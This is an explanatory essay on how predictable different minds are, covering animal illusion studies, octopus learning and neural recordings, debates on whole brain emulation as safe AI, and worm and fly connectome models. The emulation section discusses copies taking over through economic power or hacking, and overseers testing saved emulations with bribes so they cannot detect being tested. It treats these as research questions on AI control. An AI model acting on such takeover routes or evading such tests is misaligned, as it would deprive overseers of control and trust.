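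Kinship with humans does not determine which animals see the illusion. Baboons are the closest to humans of the animals compared here, but Parron and Fagot reported in 2007 that they judged the circles accurately in a test where people did not. Pigeons and dogs have tended to make the opposite mistake, choosing the circle among the large ones. Redtail splitfins, small freshwater fish that are much more distant from humans, made the human mistake in a 2015 experiment by Sovrano and colleagues. In 2025, Santacà and colleagues compared guppies with ring doves, using food as the central circle. The guppies as a group chose as people would, while the doves varied from bird to bird.

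Some of this variation may come from the methods. An animal that picks the circle surrounded by large ones may be responding to the size of the whole figure rather than misjudging the middle circle. Long training may also teach an animal to attend to the surrounding circles or to ignore them. Four-day-old chicks made the human mistake, but adult bantam chickens made the opposite one in a different experiment. People vary too, with the Himba of Namibia less susceptible to the illusion than British adults. The evidence is too inconsistent to rank species by how human-like their vision is, and it doesn't support the idea that closer relatives of humans make more human-like mistakes.

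### Matching success and matching errors

Two observers with little in common can both get a trick right. The table compares choices after a French drop, in which the magician only pretends to take the object, with choices after the same movement when the magician really took it.

| Observer | French drop | Real transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People without magic training | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
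| Magicians with at least five years' experience | Mostly right | No better than chance |
| Capuchins | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Squirrel monkeys | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Marmosets | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

Marmosets and experienced magicians both do well with the French drop, a fake transfer, but the magicians suspect a trick, while the marmosets seem to stay with the hand that first held the food. Neither does well when the transfer is real, though anyone who took their success as a sign of skill would expect both to. Different methods can lead to the same right answer, and with only two hands to choose from, even a crude rule will often be right.

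Capuchins match untrained people on both tests, including in their mistakes, and that is a better reason to expect them to match on a third. A shared mistake can have different causes, as it may with the fast pass. The evidence is stronger when a whole pattern of mistakes matches, as when crows and people both confuse similar numbers of dots.

None of these experiments asked people to predict what a jay or a monkey would choose. The closest equivalent is the researchers' own expectations, which were right about capuchins and marmosets but wrong about squirrel monkeys and about jays watching the fast pass. The researchers based all of these expectations on knowledge of the animals' hands or eyes, and could tell which were wrong only by performing the tricks for the animals.

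## Octopuses: a distant mind in the laboratory

Jays and monkeys have brains that evolved from the same vertebrate plan as ours, but octopuses are molluscs, related to snails and clams. If similarity to humans makes a mind easier to predict, octopuses should be the hardest of these animals to predict. Nobody seems to have asked untrained people to predict what an octopus will do, as researchers have with apes and dogs. The evidence comes instead from scientists who tried to train octopuses or record from their nerves.

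### A nervous system spread through the arms

An octopus has about 500 million neurons (Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues, 2025, *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*). Only about 140 million are in the brain (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2016, *Pull or Push?*), and most of the others are in the eight arms. A nerve cord runs down each arm and does much of what a spinal cord does in a vertebrate, and the suckers have their own clusters of neurons.

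An octopus's arm can do a good deal without the brain. If researchers cut the connection between arm and brain and then touch the arm or stimulate it electrically, it still moves much as an intact arm does. The instructions for these movements must be at least partly in the arm.

This makes an octopus hard to simulate. A person can perhaps imagine reaching for a crab with extra arms, but it is harder to imagine arms that work out part of the reach themselves. Octopuses do have something in common with vertebrates, since their vertical lobe, a part of the brain involved in long-term memory, works in some ways like the hippocampus. But knowing about this similarity would not have helped anyone predict what an octopus would do with a lever.

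### Three octopuses and a lever

Rats and pigeons will press a lever or peck a disc hundreds of times for small amounts of food. Psychologists train them by operant conditioning, which means rewarding a behavior so that the animal does it more often. In a 1959 paper, the pharmacologist Peter Dews described trying this with three octopuses, which he rewarded with pieces of sardine for pulling a lever.

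Two of the three octopuses, Albert and Bertram, learned to pull the lever fairly consistently. The third, Charles, braced some of his arms against the tank, wrapped others around the lever and pulled so hard that he bent it several times and finally broke it. He also tried to drag the lamp above the tank into the water, and squirted the experimenter.

Even the more cooperative octopuses tended to keep hold of the lever, so Dews had trouble telling where one pull ended and the next began. A rat lets go after each press, but octopuses explore by gripping things, and Richter and colleagues warn that an octopus hardly ever lets go of an object it has grabbed.

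A group at Macquarie University in Sydney had the same problem with levers that octopuses could pull sideways or up and down. The group then noticed that one of its three octopuses put an arm out of the water about twice an hour, and decided to reward that instead (Hales, Crancher and King, *An apparatus for operant conditioning of Octopus cyaneus Gray*). They hung a clear tube from the tank lid, and whenever the octopus raised an arm inside it to about 2 centimetres above the water, they dropped a piece of prawn onto the arm. An octopus could hold its arm up for only about five seconds, perhaps because it has no skeleton, so each response was clearly separate from the next. Crancher, King and colleagues (1972), in *Conditioning of a Free Operant in Octopus cyaneus Gray*, used this movement to study six octopuses under several schedules of reward.

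In *Octopuses*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that Dews had difficulties because the animals were bored. He doubts the usual explanation, that pulling a lever is unnatural for an octopus, since octopuses can open screw-top jars, and one even opened a jar from the inside. An octopus takes a while over each item of food, so it may not care to earn one scrap of sardine after another, and may find hauling a lamp back to its den more interesting. If he is right, Dews misjudged what octopuses want, and Dennett's method of prediction would have failed for the same reason, because it depends on knowing an agent's desires.

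The Sydney experiments support him only in part. One octopus hoarded pieces of prawn under its body and stopped responding while it ate them, and the pauses grew longer during the session. But between pauses it kept raising its arm for more, so an octopus will work repeatedly for small rewards if the action suits it. Fresh prawn may also have been more tempting than sardine.

On either explanation, the experimenters had designed the task around a rat. Other researchers found octopuses much easier to work with. *Learning in the Octopus* (Boycott, 1965) says in its summary that the animal "cooperates readily in laboratory experiments". Boycott and his colleagues usually had an octopus swim out of its den and attack an object, much as it does when hunting.

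Choosing a better task still did not make every octopus predictable. Albert, Bertram and Charles had the same lever and the same sardines, but only Charles broke the apparatus. The Sydney group also tried levers first, and learned from watching the animals, rather than from octopus biology, that raising an arm would work as a task.

### A puzzle that makes use of the grip

Richter and colleagues designed a task around octopuses' habit of pulling on things, which had disrupted Dews's experiment. They put a piece of shrimp in an L-shaped container and fitted one leg of the L into a tight hole in a partition. Pulling alone would not bring the container through, so the octopus had to stop pulling and lever the corner through the hole. The researchers later replaced the transparent partition with an opaque one, turned the container upside down, and finally varied its position at random.

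All seven octopuses passed every stage. In the last stage, they did about equally well with all four positions of the container, which suggests that they had learned a general method rather than a fixed sequence of movements. The perfect record is partly due to the researchers' choice of animals that fed readily and adapted well to people.

It was possible to predict that the octopuses would succeed, but not how long they would take. One learned to open the container in four days, then took 24 to learn to lever it through the hole. Another took 16 days to learn to open the container but only seven to learn to get it through the hole, so ranking the two by their speed on the first task would have given the wrong order for the second.

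Researchers now allow for such differences. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, octopuses learn to take crab or shrimp from a dome in four phases. The first has no time limit, and the last allows 20 minutes. An octopus moves on after two consecutive days of successful feeding and goes back a phase after two consecutive failures. This makes training more reliable without anyone having to predict how a particular octopus will do.

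### One training method and four different results

Reversal learning is a harder test of flexibility. An animal learns which of two shapes earns food, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other shape. An animal that has learned only a habit of approaching one shape must unlearn it after each reversal, while one that has learned that the rewarded shape changes can switch after a single mistake.

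Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, trained four wild-caught common octopuses in this way. The researchers showed the shapes on a screen outside the tank and stayed behind a curtain, because octopuses in earlier experiments might have picked up clues from the experimenter. Each octopus chose a shape by swimming to it and touching it. It received food for a correct choice but no electric shock for a wrong one. To pass, it had to choose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time in two sessions, where guessing would average 50 per cent.

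| Octopus | Trials to learn the original task | Trials on the first reversal | Reversals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 580 | 4 |
| 2 | 459 | 224 | 1 |
| 3 | 180 | Failed after 440 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | Failed after 1,463 | 0 |

Octopus 1 made 21 errors on the original task and 305 on the first reversal, then 93, 90 and 28 on the next three, which suggests it was learning how reversals work. Octopus 4 learned the original task fastest but never mastered the first reversal. It chose correctly in only 42 per cent of nearly 1,500 trials, which is worse than guessing. Octopus 2 was by far the slowest at first, but completed a reversal in less than half the trials octopus 1 needed for its first.

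Bublitz and colleagues expected octopuses to do well because they live short lives in the wild among changing dangers and food supplies, and so should need to adapt quickly. Similar reasoning about an animal's way of life gave successful predictions about honeyeaters, but it was right about only one octopus in four, or two in four if a single reversal counts as success.

In 1964, Mackintosh and Mackintosh had also reported better results. Their ten octopuses completed between seven and 14 reversals each, again without shocks. But to complete a reversal, an octopus needed only eight correct choices out of ten in one day. An octopus that guessed would manage that about one day in 18, but would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 16 out of 20 in even one of Bublitz's longer sessions. The easier pass mark may therefore explain some of the difference.

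Bublitz and colleagues also suggest that their animals' preferences interfered with learning. The results for octopus 2 fit this explanation. Before training, it chose an upright rectangle over a horizontal one in all ten trials. It then learned slowly when the horizontal rectangle earned food, learned faster when the upright one did, and failed when the researchers switched the reward back to the horizontal one. But preferences cannot easily explain why octopus 3, which had preferred the horizontal rectangle, failed on the reversal that made that rectangle correct.

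### Differences between individuals

Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) looked for traits that might explain such differences in 54 octopuses from the Bay of Naples (*Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*). They analysed records of how each animal reacted to prey, unfamiliar objects and other octopuses over 12 days. One test used a clear box with a live crab inside and three plugs, which an octopus could pull, unscrew or slide. About half of common octopuses solve this kind of problem at the first attempt, so predicting whether an unfamiliar animal will succeed is little better than chance.

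The octopuses that were more drawn to new objects approached the box sooner and were more likely to open it, although they did not open it sooner than the others. Someone who had watched an octopus with a few unfamiliar objects could therefore better guess how it would do with the box. The season and place of capture also mattered.

But a researcher can build up such knowledge of one octopus for only a few months before having to start again with a new animal, while people can get to know a dog or a chimpanzee over many years. Mather notes in *Behaviour Development* that cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, commonly live for only one to two years. Octopus 1 stopped cooperating during its fifth reversal, probably because of old age.

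### Preferences mistaken for learning

Researchers have sometimes misjudged what an octopus had learned. In a 1959 experiment by Sutherland and Muntz, an octopus earned food by choosing an upright rectangle over a horizontal one, and it chose correctly 92 per cent of the time. Because the experimenters had moved both shapes up and down, they wondered whether octopuses already preferred the upright one under those conditions. They tested six more animals and gave rewards at random. These octopuses usually chose the rectangle aligned with the direction of movement, picking the upright one in 21 of 22 trials when the shapes moved up and down and the horizontal one in 18 of 21 trials when they moved from side to side.

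Octopuses apparently prefer a shape that moves along its own length. Anyone who knew this rule would have predicted 39 of the 43 choices (91 per cent) without knowing what the octopus was thinking. The rule was less accurate in a later experiment by Bublitz and colleagues. They moved their shapes up and down, so an octopus following the rule would choose the upright one of two rectangles. The three octopuses whose choices between the rectangles they report chose the upright one in 16 of 25 trials before training (64 per cent).

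Boal (1996), in *A review of simultaneous visual discrimination as a method of training octopuses*, found this problem in much of the research. An animal that already prefers the rewarded object will score well from the beginning, so only improvement shows that it has learned. In her own experiment, only one of eight octopuses improved significantly in 80 trials, from 36 per cent correct in the first three days to 79 per cent in the last three.

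She also suspected that experimenters were influencing the results. In earlier work, she had failed to train octopuses at all once she removed many of the ways they could interact with her. In the new experiment, two of the octopuses did better on the two days when a guest presented the objects than on the next four, when the usual experimenter presented them. Two animals are too few to show why, but an octopus that seems to understand a task may sometimes be responding to the person running it.

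The same concerns apply to the best-known claim about octopus learning. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn by watching one another. They trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch. The watchers then tended to attack the colour they had seen attacked. This was surprising because octopuses mostly live alone. Critics proposed that watching had merely drawn the watchers' attention to one of the balls.

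Boal's review suggests treating the two colours differently. Untrained octopuses had no clear preference on the first day, but by the fifth they chose red 78 per cent of the time. An observer that chose red might therefore have done so without learning from what it watched, so observers that chose white provide better evidence of learning. Another group repeated the experiment and got consistent results, but published only an abstract.

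Both explanations predict that an octopus will attack the ball it saw another octopus attack. Their predictions would differ if the first octopus were shocked for attacking. An observer that had learned which ball was worth attacking should then avoid that ball, but one whose attention had only been drawn to the ball might attack it anyway.

### Octopuses that seem to keep track of people

Octopuses also respond to the people who study them. A 2010 experiment confirmed that giant Pacific octopuses can tell people apart even when they wear identical uniforms. Godfrey-Smith describes one octopus in New Zealand that regularly soaked one staff member for no obvious reason. He and David Scheel, who works with octopuses full-time, had the impression that the animals try to escape when nobody is looking.

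That would be another case of an animal with a very different brain taking observers into account, like the ravens that guarded their food from an unseen listener, but the evidence is weaker. People presumably stop an octopus when they see it start to climb out of a bucket, so the escapes they remember are mostly ones that began while they were looking away. Godfrey-Smith is also cautious about stories of octopuses squirting lights to put them out when no one was there. Octopuses dislike bright light, squirt at many things that annoy them, and are more likely to wander far from their dens when people are absent.

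### Twelve hours of brain signals

Recording from the brain might avoid the need to interpret any of this behaviour, but for a long time nobody could do it in an octopus that was free to move. An octopus has no skull to hold the equipment in place, and it uses its arms to pull off anything attached to the outside of its body. Radio signals also travel poorly through salt water.

Gutnick, Neef and colleagues (2023), in *Recording electrical activity from the brain of behaving octopus*, solved the problem by putting the equipment inside the animal. They adapted a small recorder that one of them had helped develop for flying birds, sealed it against water and placed it in a cavity in the octopus's body wall. Wires under the skin connected it to four electrodes in the vertical lobe and a neighbouring part of the brain. Three octopuses carried the recorder for up to 12 hours while a camera filmed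 them moving, resting and sleeping. The octopuses explored the wound with their arms but did not try to remove the equipment.

Several patterns of activity appeared in all three animals. Some were like those in mammals. For example, brief, very large pulses resembled signals from the hippocampus when many of its neurons receive input at once. The researchers think the similarity may come from how the neurons are arranged, since both areas have many parallel fibres crossing tightly packed cells. Other patterns were new, including strong waves that repeated about twice a second.

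None of the patterns was reliably connected with what the octopus was doing. The signals did not obviously change when an animal started or stopped moving, and the twice-a-second waves came and went with no apparent link to its behaviour. Some pulses resembled a mammal's brain signals, which suggested how the octopus's neurons might produce them, but this resemblance did not help predict what the animal would do next.

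An octopus brain may still be readable. The electrodes were in an area that stores new memories, and octopuses that have lost it still move and behave much as usual. Deeper areas control complex movements and would probably have been more informative, but they are harder to reach. The electrodes were also fairly large, which may have blurred the signals. Gutnick and colleagues suggest recording from the same area while an octopus learns a visual task.

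The researchers who recorded from rats on a circular track could use earlier work on place cells to interpret the signals. Gutnick's team had no comparable work on octopuses, and after 12 hours of recording they still did not know what the octopus's signals meant.

### Predicting the movement of a severed arm

Gedela and colleagues did find signals that correlated with movement, but in a much simpler situation. They anaesthetised seven octopuses and removed two arms from each, at least three weeks apart. They fixed the base of each arm in a tray of flowing seawater and inserted 16 fine electrodes into its nerve cord. Then they pinched the arm with forceps or gave it an electric pulse, and used video to classify its response as staying still, moving sideways or curling.

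They trained 16 kinds of statistical model to predict the result from the nerve signals and the location of the stimulus on the arm. The widely quoted accuracies are 88.64 per cent for whether the arm moved and 75.45 per cent for which of the three results occurred. The relevant baseline for each figure is the accuracy a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

| Question | Always giving the commonest answer (%) | Best model in repeated tests during development (%) | Same model on recordings set aside for testing (%) |
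|---|---|---|---|
| Did the arm move? | 73.18 | 88.64 | 83.64 |
| Did it stay still, move sideways or curl? | 38.18 | 75.45 | 72.73 |

The lower figure is more impressive because it is nearly twice its baseline. Arms moved in almost three-quarters of the recordings, so someone who always predicted movement would do well on the first question.

The final test of whether the arm moved used 55 recordings. The published scores imply that the model correctly identified 39 of the 40 in which the arm moved, but only seven of the 15 in which it stayed still. Always predicting movement would have been right for 40 of the 55, so the model's advantage over that strategy came entirely from the seven still arms it recognised.

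The location of the stimulus gave some information about the arm's movement. The arm moved 94 per cent of the time when the researchers stimulated it near the tip, 54 per cent near the base and 62 per cent directly on the nerve cord. Gedela and colleagues say that location alone could predict the movement with 58 per cent accuracy. They compare this with 88.64 per cent, but if the 58 per cent refers to the kind of movement, the fairer comparison is with 75.45 per cent. The nerve signals would then still improve the prediction, but by less than the comparison with 88.64 per cent suggests.

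"Predict" also overstates what the models did. They used nerve activity from the three seconds after the stimulus, and most movement happened in the first two, so much of the signal came from an arm that was already moving. The first tenth of a second was the most informative, so it may be possible to forecast movement before it starts, but the accuracies in the table come from the full three seconds.

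The test may have been too easy in another way. The 275 recordings came from the three most active electrodes in each of about 90 trials, and Gedela and colleagues do not describe keeping recordings of the same movement together when they divided the data. If they did not keep them together, a model could have been trained on one electrode's record of a movement and tested on another electrode's record of the same movement.

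Still, the accuracies are in the range that other researchers have reported for decoding arm movements in monkeys and people. The separate evolution of the octopus's nervous system may not make its signals harder to decode than a mammal's. But the severed arms moved only when stimulated. In a living octopus, the brain can start a movement, stop it or coordinate several arms, and Gedela and colleagues doubt that any single model could predict all aspects of intentional movement.

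### A signal on the skin

Researchers can observe one of the octopus's signals, its skin pattern, without surgery. The nervous system controls large numbers of tiny pigment cells in the skin and can change the pattern very quickly. *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep* (Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) uses these changes to study sleep in a small nocturnal species from Okinawa.

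A sleeping octopus is usually pale and still, but about once an hour its eyes and body twitch and its skin runs through a rapid series of patterns for about a minute. The brain is about as busy in this "active" sleep as when the animal is awake, which is also true of rapid eye movement sleep in mammals. Recordings from octopuses with their heads held in place showed that the brain areas busiest during waking also tended to be the busiest during active sleep. An observer can tell from the skin which kind of sleep the animal is in.

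People can predict when the next episode will come. Episodes came about five minutes closer together for each extra degree of water temperature, which accounted for about half of the variation in timing. When researchers interrupted an episode, the next one came about 22 minutes sooner than usual. Someone with a thermometer and a clock could use these rules without knowing why octopuses sleep.

The skin patterns that appear during sleep are much harder to predict. They closely matched patterns the animals used when awake, but came in a different order each time. The octopus may be practising its control of the skin or reactivating memories of the day, and nobody yet knows which. A viewer can recognise a daytime camouflage pattern without knowing what, if anything, it represents during sleep.

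Much of the brain's activity also doesn't show on the skin. During quiet sleep, parts of the brain produced short bursts of waves similar to the "sleep spindles" of mammals. Only 11 per cent of more than 18,000 such bursts occurred within ten seconds of a flash of colour on the skin, so someone watching from outside the tank would have had no sign of the rest.

Skin patterns may be a less reliable guide to an octopus when it is awake than when it is asleep, because some of them evolved to hide the animal or to mislead or frighten whoever is watching. A sleeping octopus is normally out of sight in its den, so its patterns are less likely to be for an audience. Electrode recordings have the advantage that octopuses did not evolve to influence the people who read them.

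### What measurement still requires

Measurements can take the place of similarity to humans, but researchers still have to connect them with something they already know about the animal. Gedela's models could learn which nerve signals went with a curl only because people had watched the videos and labelled the curls. Pophale's team could interpret the skin patterns of sleeping octopuses because they had seen the same patterns on waking ones and had also recorded from the brain.

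Electrodes are also not always the best way to predict what an octopus will do. The rule about moving rectangles was right 91 per cent of the time in the experiment that revealed it, which needed only two shapes and a patient observer. That task was much narrower than reading a nerve cord, so the percentages can't show which method is better, but finding the rule took far fewer resources and left the octopus intact. The rule did less well in Bublitz's laboratory, so such rules need checking whenever the setting changes. A decoder trained only on severed arms must need the same checking.

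Unfamiliarity causes the most trouble at the beginning. In the thirteen years between Dews's paper on the lever and the Sydney group's paper on raised arms, researchers mistook preferences for learning and an unsuitable task for an uncooperative animal. They could correct these mistakes because the octopuses did little harm while people learned about them. For example, Charles broke a lever, but Dews could still record what had happened.

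## Copying a human brain, exactly or loosely

A computer running a copy of a specific person's brain would be at the opposite extreme from an octopus. Nobody has built such a whole brain emulation, but researchers have long argued about whether it would be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. If likeness to humans makes a mind easier to oversee, the effect should be strongest for an emulation.

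*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original brain for the same internal reasons. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

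### The case for emulation, and Bostrom's doubts

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says emulations are attractive because they are a "relatively known quantity". People already know a good deal about what humans can do, what they want and how they go wrong.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, gives more specific reasons. An emulation would have compassion and other human values to the extent that the copied person had them, so nobody would need to define fairness or happiness for a machine. Psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen it for antisocial tendencies. Small copying errors might do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances. A dangerous emulation would be less of an emergency than other dangerous AI, because the world already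 has billions of human-level minds and none has taken it over.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less confident in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to that part of the book, lists three supposed advantages of emulation that he considered: people would understand an emulation's abilities better than those of other AI, an emulation would inherit human motives, and emulations might lead to superintelligence more slowly, leaving more time to react.

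Bostrom doubted all three. Knowing what a person can do is not enough to predict how their mind will respond to modification, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. A copy might need to be more accurate to preserve human motives than to do useful work, and humans are often not very nice. He also saw no clear reason why emulations would slow progress.

He also worried that a world that built emulations first would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, because other AI would eventually become more powerful than emulations. Emulations might make the second transition safer. Salamon imagines a project four years ahead of its rivals whose emulations think a thousand times faster than people, giving them the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety. Bostrom was unsure whether this help would outweigh the risk of the extra transition. Eth thinks it probably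 would, because if a team of very capable emulations could not build other AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to manage it.

### Why a loose copy might be the worst choice

Bostrom objected most firmly to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying anyone's brain. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) compares its builders to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. The builders could succeed without understanding what they had made, whereas programmers working from mathematical principles would be more likely to understand their system. Bostrom objects to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs on huge computers, for the same reason.

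Eth accepts Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous of the three routes and illustrates it with a graph that plots how safe an AI is likely to be against how similar it is to a human brain. AI programmed from scratch is the least similar, neuromorphic AI comes next, and an emulation of a particular person is the most similar.

Eth combines two effects of making an AI more like a human brain. Safety steadily falls because a more brain-like AI tends to be messier and harder to align with whatever values its makers choose. But safety rises when the AI becomes especially similar to a human brain, because it would already contain human values. Together, these effects produce a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as an AI becomes somewhat brain-like, then rises as it approaches an exact copy, and ends higher than it began.

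A simple equation shows what this shape depends on. Let *s* be similarity, from 0 for an AI with nothing in common with a brain to 1 for an exact copy:

safety = *c* − *ms* + *v*(*s*)

Here *c* is the safety of an AI with no similarity, *m* is the rate at which messiness reduces safety, and *v*(*s*) is the safety that human values add at similarity *s*, starting from zero. Safety falls where *v* rises at a rate below *m*. If *v* were proportional to *s*, safety would follow a straight line, and partial similarity could not be worse than both extremes. For safety to dip in between, most of the benefit of human values must come at high similarity. An exact copy is safer than an AI with no similarity only if *v*(1) is greater than *m*.

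Eth argued for the J-curve without safety measurements for the three kinds of AI, and nobody knows how much of a brain must be copied to reproduce its values. Similarity to a brain also varies in more than one way. An AI with the brain's learning rules but not its social instincts might be much more dangerous than one with the instincts but not the learning rules, even if both copied the same amount of the brain. Steven Byrnes's brain-like AGI would copy the brain's learning and motivation algorithms, while the company Conjecture's cognitive emulation would imitate human reasoning, so neither has an obvious place on Eth's axis.

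The left-hand end of the curve may also be too high. Bostrom and Eth compared neuromorphic AI with systems that programmers might understand well. Today's leading AI systems are large trained networks, and their developers cannot explain much of what happens inside them. Neuromorphic AI might be no harder to understand than these systems.

There is some evidence from animals that partial similarity can make prediction worse than no similarity. Bonobo threats misled listeners more than threats from macaques, which are more distantly related to humans, but chimpanzee threats did not.

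Competition could also push exact copies towards the dangerous middle of the curve. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a suggestion by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, that there may be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that are not quite human. Someone might make an emulation less human if that made it better at something.

### A familiar mind in unfamiliar conditions

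Even a perfect copy would soon live in conditions no human has experienced. Salamon points out that its owners could copy it as easily as any other software, run it on faster computers, or save it at a moment of peak productivity and return it to that state whenever its mood changed. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation would experience almost three years for each day its overseer experienced.

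Psychologists have studied people, who, unlike emulations, cannot run at different speeds or interact with copies of themselves. Their tests might still work on an emulation, but researchers would have to check.

Editing emulations would make the tests even less reliable. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part has unexpected effects elsewhere, and says that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Eth replies that emulations would not want to turn themselves into agents they disapproved of. But to avoid that, they would have to foresee what each edit would do, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could.

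Humans are dangerous even without editing, because they lie and some abuse power when they get it. Eth expects the public to favour copying unusually ethical people, at least at first. But he acknowledges that market forces in the economy Hanson describes would favour profitable emulations, and that this would probably have a much stronger effect than the public's preference. No human has been able to make a million copies of themselves, which weakens Eth's point that no human has taken over the world. Salamon warns that a group of copies of one person might take over through economic power or hacking.

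The best reply to these objections is that software is easier to test than a person. An overseer could save an emulation, offer it a bribe, record what it did, then restore the saved version and try a larger bribe. Unlike a laboratory animal, the emulation could face the same choice thousands of times without remembering earlier trials, so it would have less chance to work out that it was being tested.

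But this advantage comes from being software, so an AI with nothing human about it could go through the same tests. Human likeness might help people choose the right temptations to test and interpret the results. It would also make the tests harder to justify, since an emulation that was like a person might have as strong a claim as a person not to be copied, deceived and reset. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections could rule out this kind of control.

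### Which kind would come first

Trying to emulate a human brain, the safest kind of brain-like AI, might produce the most dangerous kind first. Bostrom expected early emulation to yield "a distorted human-ish mind", and thought the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before that. Salamon says emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up work on other brain-like AI.

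At the workshop that Wiley describes, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research would not necessarily help AI much. Emulation requires accurate low-level models of neurons, which a team might build without learning the principles behind intelligence. Koene founded the organisation that held the workshop, and it promotes emulation, but the distinction is reasonable. Eth similarly says that neuromorphic AI depends more on understanding concepts and emulation more on understanding details.

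Eth recommends developing tiny probes that could record inside a living brain, because he thinks brain emulation is unlikely without them. He also says the probes could reveal how neural circuits are built and what they do, which is knowledge needed to build neuromorphic AI. His proposal would be safer only if the probes helped emulation considerably more than they helped neuromorphic AI.

### What a worm's wiring leaves out

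All these plans assume that a sufficiently detailed brain scan would let us reproduce what the brain does. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test because researchers published the first map of its nervous system in 1986 and it has only 188 neurons in its head.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate these neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. They combined results from 113 worms and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then compared the responses with those of a computer model that was based on the wiring diagram and included indirect routes as well as direct connections.

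The wiring was of some use, since pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses. But its predictions of how large each response would be were worse than giving the average response for every pair. Many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

One reason is that a map of connections does not always show what they do. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it by releasing a neuropeptide, a small protein-like molecule. Even when Randi's group adjusted the strength and direction of every connection to fit the measurements, agreement was still poor.

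Some signals also don't travel along the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells the neurons don't touch. In mutant worms that lacked one of the main mechanisms for this signaling, the wiring diagram predicted responses somewhat better, though still not well.

The worms could not move during these recordings, and their genetic modifications made them less active than normal worms. Even so, the measured responses predicted the neurons' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a more recent model, whose neurons settle into a pattern that favours crawling forwards. Other researchers have found the same bias in the worm's own network.

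### How a fly model predicted feeding

A much simpler model based on wiring worked surprisingly well for the fruit fly brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models about 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, fires when they reach a threshold and then resets. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses it has, and the researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

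The researchers tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the part of the brain that controls feeding. They activated each type in the model and checked whether this triggered a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. Then they used light to activate the same types in living flies.

| Model's prediction | Feeding tube extended | Feeding tube did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Would extend | 10 | 1 |
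| Would not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Always predicting "no" would have scored 87 per cent, because most types had no effect. Better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would extend the tube did so, compared with 14 of the 106 types overall. It missed the other four. When the researchers activated the model neurons four times as fast, it produced five more false alarms.

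This success depended on the wiring. When Shiu's group activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths.

Some of the model's mistakes have causes like those in the worm. Activating a type of neuron called Usnea makes a real fly extend its feeding tube, but not the model fly. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides. The model also gets a type called Phantom wrong. Phantom probably works by silencing another neuron that normally suppresses feeding, but every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence.

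The fly model probably did better than the worm model partly because it only had to predict whether one motor neuron would fire, while the worm model had to predict the size of the response in thousands of neuron pairs. Shiu's group also chose to model feeding because its inputs and outputs were already well understood. People should be harder to predict from wiring alone. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to another and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

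The researchers succeeded with the fly because they could run a model of its brain and see what happened, without having to imagine being a fly. Their success also didn't depend on the fly being like a human. A good enough copy would make any mind more predictable in this way, including an octopus's.

### Lifelike flies and unfinished brains

Several fly brain models now control virtual bodies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes one that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026. The model has 139,255 neurons and makes a simulated fly walk and groom itself. It cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections with experience.

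In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's central nervous system, made by Google, the research centre HHMI Janelia and others. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. People on social media soon shared demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could examine did not use the fly's wiring to turn sensation into movement. One virtual fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had been trained on a single track and did not work on others.

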